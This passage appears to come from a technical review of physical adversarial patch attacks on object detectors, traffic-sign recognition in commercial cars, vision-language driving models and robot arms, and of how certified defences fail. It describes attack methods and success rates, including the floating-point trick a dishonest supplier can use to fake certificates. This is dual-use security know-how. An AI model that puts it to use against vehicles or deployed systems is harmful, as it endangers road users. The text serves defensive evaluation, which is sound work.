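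Close-up phone photographs of the same prints still triggered false detections, so printing alone hadn't destroyed the patterns. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches lost strength mainly because of the change in scale. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2 m patch at 122 m is only 10 pixels wide, but these patches were optimised at widths of 160 or 320 pixels. Only one patch was optimised over a range of sizes, from half to double the original.

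In the experiment, patches designed with little regard for distance failed from this height, though better ones might work. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that even an attacker with far greater resources would struggle to make a patch that works in a wide range of conditions.

Woo and Lee report more success from lower heights. Their physical tests used 7,351 frames of three cars, filmed from a building about 40 m high and from a drone at about 60 m. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 m, so with the same example camera it would be about 30 pixels wide at 40 m and 20 at 60 m. They optimised the patches over changes in size, rotation and brightness.

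| Patch | Digital test: fall in objectness | Street, 40 m: objectness left | Car park, 60 m: objectness left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 20% to 34% | 21% to 75% |
| Around the car | 86% | 43% to 75% | not reported |

The strips around the car did best in the digital test, but once printed, they did worse than the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement and on the background, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible.

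A lower objectness score doesn't necessarily mean the detector missed the car. Part of the drop may come just from covering the roof, since a random pattern there lowered the score by 29% in the digital test. The physical results include no random pattern for comparison. The table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may be older than the 2026 study.

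### Attacks that survive printing

Some attackers include the real printer and camera in the optimisation instead of simulating them. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested this on six ImageNet photographs, making faint changes to the whole of each picture. A ResNet-50 classified five of the six correctly, both in the file and in print.

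An ordinary PGD attack that changed each colour value by at most 4/255 caused all six images to be misclassified as digital files, but only three when printed. Xu and colleagues then used photographs of the printouts to guide the attack. This version caused all six to be misclassified in print but only three as files, because adapting the attack to the printer and camera had weakened it on the files.

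This result shows that printing and photography are not a reliable defence, even against changes that people can barely see. But the conditions suited the attacker. The team used one printer and one phone, photographed flat sheets, and aligned the pictures using printed markers. They made 113 printouts. Attackers who can't run repeated tests with a similar camera would find the attack much harder.

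Xu and colleagues tested faint patches only in a driving simulator, using 20 scenes. Changing a picture on a screen in the scene by at most 8/255 reduced a detector's average precision from 43.3% to 4.2%.

Biton and colleagues also optimised patches in the real world, using a projector to display each new version on the object. They demonstrated this outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. The attack needs a stationary object with a suitable surface and a clear line of sight, and it works better on light-coloured surfaces.

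Two studies from 2026 report success with ordinary printed patches. In one, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu et al., 2026), volunteers wore a patch 24 cm wide at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m and angles of −30, 0 and 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. The researchers describe the success rate as consistently high when the person faced the camera and acceptable at 30 degrees.

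Yan and colleagues treat 1.5 m as long range for surveillance, but this is very close for a camera on a street or a car. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, their patch would be 160 pixels wide at 1.5 m and 24 at 10 m. The experiment shows that a printed patch can hide a person at close range, but it does not establish how quickly the effect fades with distance.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present photographs in which printed patches stop a detector from finding vehicles and people. They describe the physical success rates as high but don't report the rates, the distances or the number of trials. Their measurements come from digital tests. On MS-COCO, the patch reduced the average precision of three detectors to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a plain grey patch. This is good evidence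 that the digital attack works, but the photographs show only that the printed version can work, not how often. Zhu and colleagues tested the detectors alone, not as part of a commercial car.

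## Why fooling the model may not fool the whole system

A printed patch that reliably fools a known model may still have no effect on a real car. The attacker usually doesn't know which model the car uses, so they design the patch on a different one and hope it also works on the car's. The car's software also combines many frames and may compare the camera's results with a map or other sensors. The error has to occur at the right distance and last long enough to change how the car drives.

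The secrecy of the model may be the weakest of these obstacles. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) fooled their own sign-recognition model over 90% of the time in drive-by tests. They argued that an attacker could buy or rent the target car, show it many images and train a substitute model on its outputs.

### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks transfer to cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which makes five functions to attack. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers (RP2, SIB and FTE) and used two public detectors to design the stickers. For each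 of the 30 combinations of method, detector and function, they drove past the altered sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| **All three** | **51.6% on average** | **2 of 30 (6.67%)** |

Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car the paper calls C2, and both patches worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked. FTE had the highest published transfer rate and had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars.

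The 6.67% is an average over very different cases. Two of the six patches tried on C2's stop-sign function worked every time, while no patch worked on any of the other four functions. Each test also had only three runs, so a patch that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three in about one test out of 20, and a patch that works 63% of the time would fail in all three about as often.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But they counted every car sold by five brands to get that figure, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

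### Signs that stay in memory

One likely reason for the failures is a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. In three of the four cars, the system stores a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed the sign. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove on. The three cars still registered the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

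To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the system could otherwise detect the sign. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose the camera takes ten frames during the approach, and the attack fools the model in each frame with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

$$\text{hiding: } 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad \text{false sign: } 1 - 0.1^{10} \approx 0.9999999999.$$

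Even a false sign that works in only 30% of frames would appear at least once in 97% of approaches.

Real frames aren't independent. Neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same distance and angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than this calculation suggests, and creating a false one is harder.

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to convert frame-by-frame results into success rates for a whole approach. They divide the detection distance *d* into *n* segments and measure the share *f*ᵢ of frames that the attack fools in each. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a detection, it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. The success rates for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for false signs, or "appearing attacks" (SysAA), are

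$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}.$$

The table applies the first formula to printed patches that hide stop signs. The "known model" is the one each attack was designed for, and the last two columns are averages over six other models.

| Attack | Known model, frames fooled | Known model, whole approach | Other models, frames fooled | Other models, whole approach |
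|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE does badly on its own model because it fools that model in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 m, and one weak stretch is enough to reveal the sign. A false sign can still succeed often while fooling the model in few frames. SIB's false stop sign fools the known model in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack does, but its success rate over a whole approach is 87.6% on that model and 64.2% on the others.

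These revised rates depend heavily on *t*. The experiments show only that *t* is at most one second, and the paper averages over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, SIB's measurements give a hiding rate of about 70% if *t* is 1 second and 0.1% if it is 0.05 seconds, so the 45.1% is a rough estimate at best.

The formula also suggests that the rooftop tests made the attack harder than it would be at normal road speeds, because a car has six times as many chances to detect a sign at 5 mph as at 30 mph. Some of the patches that failed might work at the higher speeds.

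Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. C1, the only car without memory, resisted all six patches, perhaps because the patches transferred poorly. Two patches still hid the stop sign from C2, which has memory.

Maps can't explain the failures either, because no map lists temporary signs on a rooftop. On a public road, a map could supply a sign that the camera misses. But Wang and colleagues identified 13 brands that offer sign recognition and found no evidence that 12 of them use anything except the camera for it. Radar and lidar can help a car detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses, but they are little help in reading a speed limit.

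### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Even if a patch hides a sign in many frames, the car may still stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs outdoors and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. They then used these rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five attacks they tested made the car run a stop sign, although the best had a 71.2% success rate against the detector alone.

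The attacks failed at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, it needs about 15 m to stop. With SIB's patch on the sign, one detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 m away, early enough for the car to stop.

The 71.2% is misleading because it includes misses that the attack didn't cause. It is RP2's average success rate over distances of up to 45 m, but beyond 20 m the detector never found the unaltered sign either, so the attack scored about 100% there without having any effect. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. RP2's 56.8% in the previous table includes the same kind of misses between 20 and 30 m. Much of the gap between the model's errors and the car's behaviour therefore comes from counting these misses as successful attacks.

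The team then redesigned the attacks for the distances that affect braking, which raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because they were not designed for a moving car. The simulation may also have made the sign too hard to hide, because it dropped detections at random, as if the frames were independent.

Timing also matters for false signs. A single false detection is enough to put a sign on the dashboard, but it may come too late to stop the car. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or logos but that a model labels as traffic signs. Their attack, DiffSign, made a simulated car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did.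 The model recognised the false signs from those earlier attacks only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

### Attacks that worked on real cars

Several years before the four-car study, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the automotive company Harman fooled a production car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, they altered speed-limit signs to make the car display a different limit, without knowing anything about its model. They showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, photographed them from several positions and tested the photographs on a second classifier. About 100 candidates passed, and the team printed a few of them. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h.

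The 40% is a share of the printed signs, not of the 1,500 candidates, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.67%. Selecting signs this way doesn't make the threat less realistic, since an attacker would also discard weak candidates before printing. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, even though a hiding attack tries to achieve that. They counted it as a success if the recognition system froze for about a minute.

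DiffSign did even better in 2025. Ma and colleagues drove two commercial cars past their posters, ten times for each scenario, and the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of the runs. They had designed the posters on a public detector, so the attack transferred to the cars with little difficulty. An observer in the back seat judged success from the displays, so the 97% measures false recognition, not unnecessary braking. The contrast with the four-car study fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, though the attack method and probably the cars also differed.

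### Driving models and robots in 2026

Some newer driving systems use a single model to turn camera images into driving decisions, which leaves fewer steps that could correct an error. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language models, which describe the scene and recommend an action in words. When the researchers put patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a simulator, the models recommended an unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without a patch.

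The errors also came in long runs, averaging six to eight frames taken half a second apart. If ten frames were independent and the attack fooled 75% of them, the longest run of errors would average only about five frames. A filter that requires three to five frames to agree would therefore often accept the wrong answer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by the same group, reports that patches designed for one of these models kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others. They transferred much better than those in the four-car study, but all three models are public and rely only on a camera, and two have similar image encoders. In both studies, success means an unsafe recommendation in one frame, not a collision.

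Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, measured success over whole journeys. The attacker drives about 12 m ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, watches the victim through a rear camera, and changes the pattern whenever the victim drifts off the attacker's chosen route, which a printed patch can't do. In simulation, the attack led each of two driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, success fell from 25 of 26 routes with one junction to 20 of 26 with three, and heavy rain or glare from a low sun could make the attack fail. The physical tests used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen.

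Results from a single scene can be misleading. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a simulated patch had a 100% success rate against four driving planners on one recorded drive. Across the full set of drives, one planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3%. A random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner on the single drive, but it did not change that planner's collision rate.

A robot arm with a fixed camera is an easier target than a car, because the attacker can keep the patch facing the lens. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test of an 18 cm printed patch on such an arm, using a publicly available model. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The test is good evidence of a system-level effect because it counts completed tasks,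 not errors in single frames. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) addresses the transfer of attacks between robot models. It uses one physical patch, and the attacker selects which object to disrupt by where they place it.

### How much the obstacles protect

These results support the view that tests on isolated models have overstated the threat. A published patch copied onto a stop sign will probably have no effect on a randomly chosen car. Attack papers that report only the share of frames fooled provide little evidence about road safety, especially if they include distances at which the model also misses the clean sign.

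But a determined attacker could rent a C2, try all six patches and keep the two that work. The same patch might then work on every C2 with the same software until the manufacturer changes it. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer for this reason. The low average is useful for estimating the harm from careless attackers, but the 100% success rate on one function matters more for a security assessment. Attacks have also improved, as DiffSign and the redesigned stop-sign attacks show.

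The obstacles are not reliable defences either. Spatial memorisation makes it harder to hide a sign, but it also makes the system remember a false sign until the car has driven past it.

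## How a certified model can still fail

A deployed model can fail on a certified image if the attacker changes the image by more than the certificate's stated budget, or if the software doesn't calculate what the proof describes. It can also fail on images that never had a certificate, and a single percentage for the whole test set doesn't show which kinds of image these are.

### Stickers have no fixed size in pixels

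Suppose a car's software shrinks the full camera frame to 224 by 224 pixels, and a square sticker 10 m away appears 32 pixels wide in the smaller image. The sticker covers 2% of the frame, and a certificate for a 32-pixel patch applies. At 5 m, the sticker is 64 pixels wide and covers 8% of the frame, so the certificate no longer applies.

The table shows what happens to PatchCleanser if the defender prepared its 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch. Each mask is 64 pixels wide.

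| Distance | Sticker width | Share of the frame | Positions where one mask hides the whole sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 pixels | 2.0% | all 37,249 |
| 8 m | 40 pixels | 3.2% | 22,500 of 34,225 |
| 5 m | 64 pixels | 8.2% | 36 of 25,921 |
| 4 m | 80 pixels | 12.8% | none |

The double-masking proof still holds wherever one mask hides the whole patch. At 8 m this covers about two thirds of the positions, but the attacker can pick one of the others. Tilting the sticker also takes up more of the budget, because a square turned by 45 degrees only fits inside an upright square about 1.4 times as wide. A 32-pixel certificate therefore covers a sticker at that angle only up to about 22 pixels wide.

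The remedy is to plan for the patch's apparent size at the shortest distance at which the model's answer still matters. A car that has to decide 15 m before a sign can ignore the sticker's size at 5 m if it keeps its earlier answer. Xiang and colleagues tested how overestimating the patch affects accuracy by keeping the real patch at 32 by 32 pixels and raising the defender's estimate of its area to as much as four times the true value. Clean accuracy hardly changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually. Because the masks depend only on the estimate, a fourfold overestimate should give about the same certified accuracy as a real patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 46.1%, compared with 62.1% when the estimate is correct.

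Many systems first locate an object and then classify a crop around it, which largely removes the problem of distance. A sticker 15 cm wide on a sign 75 cm wide covers 4% of a tight crop, whether the sign is 5 m or 50 m away. A 32-pixel certificate on such a crop holds for an upright sticker up to about 10.7 cm wide. But the crop comes from a detector, which the sticker may also affect, and the classifier's certificate doesn't limit the detector's error. If the detector draws a box half as wide as it should, the sticker's share of the crop can quadruple.

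### Attacks of another kind

Some attacks are too large for any useful patch or norm budget. A shadow that darkens half of the dog photograph by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes 75,264 colour values and has an L2 size of about 27, far beyond the usual certified radii. The change of 0.1 is also about three times an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the shadow covers 25 times the area of a 2% patch. Light from a projector can cause equally widespread changes. Rotating the photograph by one degree shifts the parts near its edge by about two pixels, which changes values wherever there is an outline or a texture.

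Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for large changes that people would hardly notice and that would leave the model with a wrong label and a strong certificate. Despite its name, their Shadow Attack doesn't simulate real shadows. It searches for a change *δ* that maximises

$$L(x+\delta) - \lambda_c\,C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\,\mathrm{Dissim}(\delta).$$

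The first term rewards a confident wrong answer. The others penalise changes to the average colour, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. The formula does not keep *δ* within the certified radius.

An attack on randomized smoothing has to make the model give most of the noisy copies of an image the same wrong label, so Ghiasi and colleagues averaged *L* over 400 copies. On images where the smoothed model had not abstained, the attack always succeeded when it could change the three colour channels separately, and succeeded 98.5% of the time when it had to change all three by the same amount. The table gives the average certified radius.

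| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues describe their attack images as having larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. They tried ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a longer search might have found stronger certificates. Even the smaller radii are a problem for anyone who treats a certificate as evidence that the label is right.

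The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines two of the bounding methods described earlier. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 33% of the attack images got a wrong label with a certificate. Only 28% to 29% of natural images got the right label with one. (For the smaller budget of 2/255, the paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, while its table implies 46% to 50%.)

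These certificates are all correct. Each proves that the model gives the same label to every image within a small distance of the attack image, but the original photograph lies outside that distance.

Certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip every smaller change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduces an attack that uses certificates to search for small adversarial changes. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. A service that only needs to return a label therefore has some reason to keep the radius private, although doing so doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail.

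Researchers can also certify models against other kinds of change. *COMMIT* does so for certain changes to a scene, and Voráček and Hein mention certificates based on measures of visual similarity. But each certificate needs its own definition of the allowed changes, and a developer has to decide which changes an attacker could plausibly make.

### When the computer rounds differently from the proof

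Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Subtracting first gives 1, so the result also depends on the order of operations. Rounding can affect both the deployed network and the certifier's calculation of the radius.

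Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a complete verifier. They dimmed test images until the verifier could only just certify them, used it to find the most dangerous allowed change, and then made tiny random adjustments. They tried this with five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics processors. All five produced false certificates, but in different numbers. A fast method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82 successful attacks.

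Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations on unaltered test images. They moved each image towards the nearest class boundary until the label changed, then checked whether a verifier would certify exactly that distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a Lipschitz certifier that used exact arithmetic for its own calculations, so only the network's rounding could cause errors.

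| Test | Certification method | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, dimmed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | complete verifier | 82 of 320 cases |
| Jin and colleagues, ordinary MNIST network | mixed-integer solver | 1,531 of 9,671 images |
| Jin and colleagues, MNIST network with one hidden unit | β-CROWN | 53 of 2,078 images |
| Murray, three ordinary networks at standard radii | Lipschitz | none |
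| Murray, MNIST network with altered weights | Lipschitz | 24 of 9,549 images |
| Murray, CIFAR-10 network with altered weights | Lipschitz | 370 images, or 7.9% |

The counts for ordinary networks are high because the tests were deliberately run at the very edge of what the verifier could certify. In their neural network tests, Jin and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic to measure the size of each change, so some changes may actually lie just outside the radius. When they measured strictly for linear classifiers on MNIST, their best success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. Rounding therefore poses little risk to honest developers at the usual budgets, although neither study rules out larger errors.

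A dishonest supplier is more dangerous because it can enlarge rounding errors on purpose. Murray added a million to every value in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network remained certified. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are a sixteenth apart, so rounding errors exceed the small differences between the class scores. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an accuracy test would not expose the change.

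Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can pass verification and then fail on the customer's hardware. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds its calculations.

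Certifying a slightly smaller radius isn't a reliable remedy either. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could attack even after reducing its certified radius by 0.1. Sounder remedies bound the rounding error explicitly:

- Jin and colleagues carry a lower and an upper limit through every step of the radius calculation and report the lower result. Their attacks on random linear classifiers then never succeeded.
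- Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere within the budget, and requires the margin to absorb it. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It handles only fully connected networks, and the program itself, unlike the theory behind it, has no machine-checked proof.
- For randomized smoothing, Voráček and Hein draw the noisy pixel values directly from a fixed grid, using random integers and probabilities calculated precisely in advance. In their earlier counterexample, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, safely below the 0.82 to the point with the other label. An ImageNet certificate takes 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65 if all images share the same noise, and 129 seconds with fresh noise for each.
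- Jia and Rinard suggest networks restricted to a coarse set of values, so that every implementation gets identical results. Szász and colleagues likewise mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error.

Masking certificates depend less on exact arithmetic. Their proof requires only that the clean and attacked photographs get the same label once a mask has made them identical. Rounding doesn't break this if the computer always does the calculation the same way. But some systems add numbers in a varying order, which could change which of two nearly tied scores is higher. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the order of operations and running the certification test on the software and hardware they will deploy. These steps wouldn't fix a defence such as CertMask, whose voting rule has no proof.

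### Averages over classes and datasets

Certified accuracy averaged over all classes can also be misleading for a particular use. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on individual ImageNet classes, for example, ranges from 4% to 100%. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so 4% is two images, and even 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 94%. A developer who cares about one class needs many more labelled examples of it than the validation set contains.

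*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares robustness across classes in 22 models from RobustBench. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "automobile" was the strongest in ten. This consistency suggests that some classes are inherently harder to protect, perhaps because they resemble other classes, as cats resemble dogs. Two of the five ImageNet models had a class that scored 0.000.

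Shah and colleagues call these scores certified, but they calculate them from the model's confidence on unattacked images. Their formula would give an L2 radius of about 1.2 to an undefended network that is 99% sure of the right label, although much smaller attacks fool such networks. The scores are better evidence of differences in confidence than of proven robustness.

The paper also reports that more robust models perform less equally across classes, which is true of the absolute gap between the best and worst class but not of the ratio. In the CIFAR-10 model with the widest gap, the best class scores 0.65 and the worst 0.22, a ratio of about three to one. Another model has roughly half that gap, but its best class scores more than ten times as high as its worst.

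Results vary just as much between datasets. Xiang and colleagues trained the same transformer on six datasets and defended it against a patch covering 2% to 2.4% of the image.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 97.8% | 71.7% |
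| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 92.7% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to certified accuracy. The flower and house-number models differ by less than two points in clean accuracy but by 26 points in certified accuracy. A mask can hide the part of a digit that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, while a partly masked flower is usually still recognisable.

A model's certified accuracy can fall when conditions change. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so a model that recognises only half the signs at night has a certified accuracy of at most 50% in those conditions, whatever it scored by day. Developers can measure the effect by running the certification test on labelled images from the place of use and reporting the results by class, lighting and distance.

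### Do weak physical attacks make certificates needless?

Printed patches often fail against real systems, as the tests on commercial cars showed. It might therefore seem excessive to prove that a model withstands every pattern of pixels, including those no printer can produce. Some images without a certificate are probably already safe from any real sticker, and a defence that tries to certify them may be slower or less accurate as a result.

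But assuming weaker patterns wouldn't make the proofs much easier. Masking defences remove the patch whatever it contains, so their certificates would stay the same. Interval bounds would improve if printed colours always produced pixel values between 0.1 and 0.9, but the starting ranges would be only 20% narrower. The defender would also have to show that no attacker could go outside that range with a screen, a lamp or reflective material. The failed attacks don't establish this, because they involved only the patches that researchers tried, and later attacks on commercial cars succeeded far more often.

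A digital patch certificate covers every printed patch whose whole effect stays inside the certified region. The attacker may use any ink, lighting or viewing angle, and the defender doesn't have to simulate any of them. However, a real sticker can affect pixels outside its outline. JPEG compression works on blocks of pixels, so the patch can alter the rest of any block it touches, and resizing blends its edges with the surroundings. A slightly larger budget can allow for both of these effects, but not for a bright sticker that causes the camera to darken the whole frame, because that changes every pixel.

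Certificates can therefore be stricter than necessary about a patch's content but too lenient about its size and side effects. How much this matters depends on the system. Someone who uploads an image file controls its pixels exactly, so the limitations of printing offer no protection. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt faces printed patches, but its distance from the objects is known, so the developer can measure how many pixels the largest plausible sticker would cover. For a car that classifies full frames, a sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches, so any claim based on a patch certificate also has to state a sticker size and a minimum distance.
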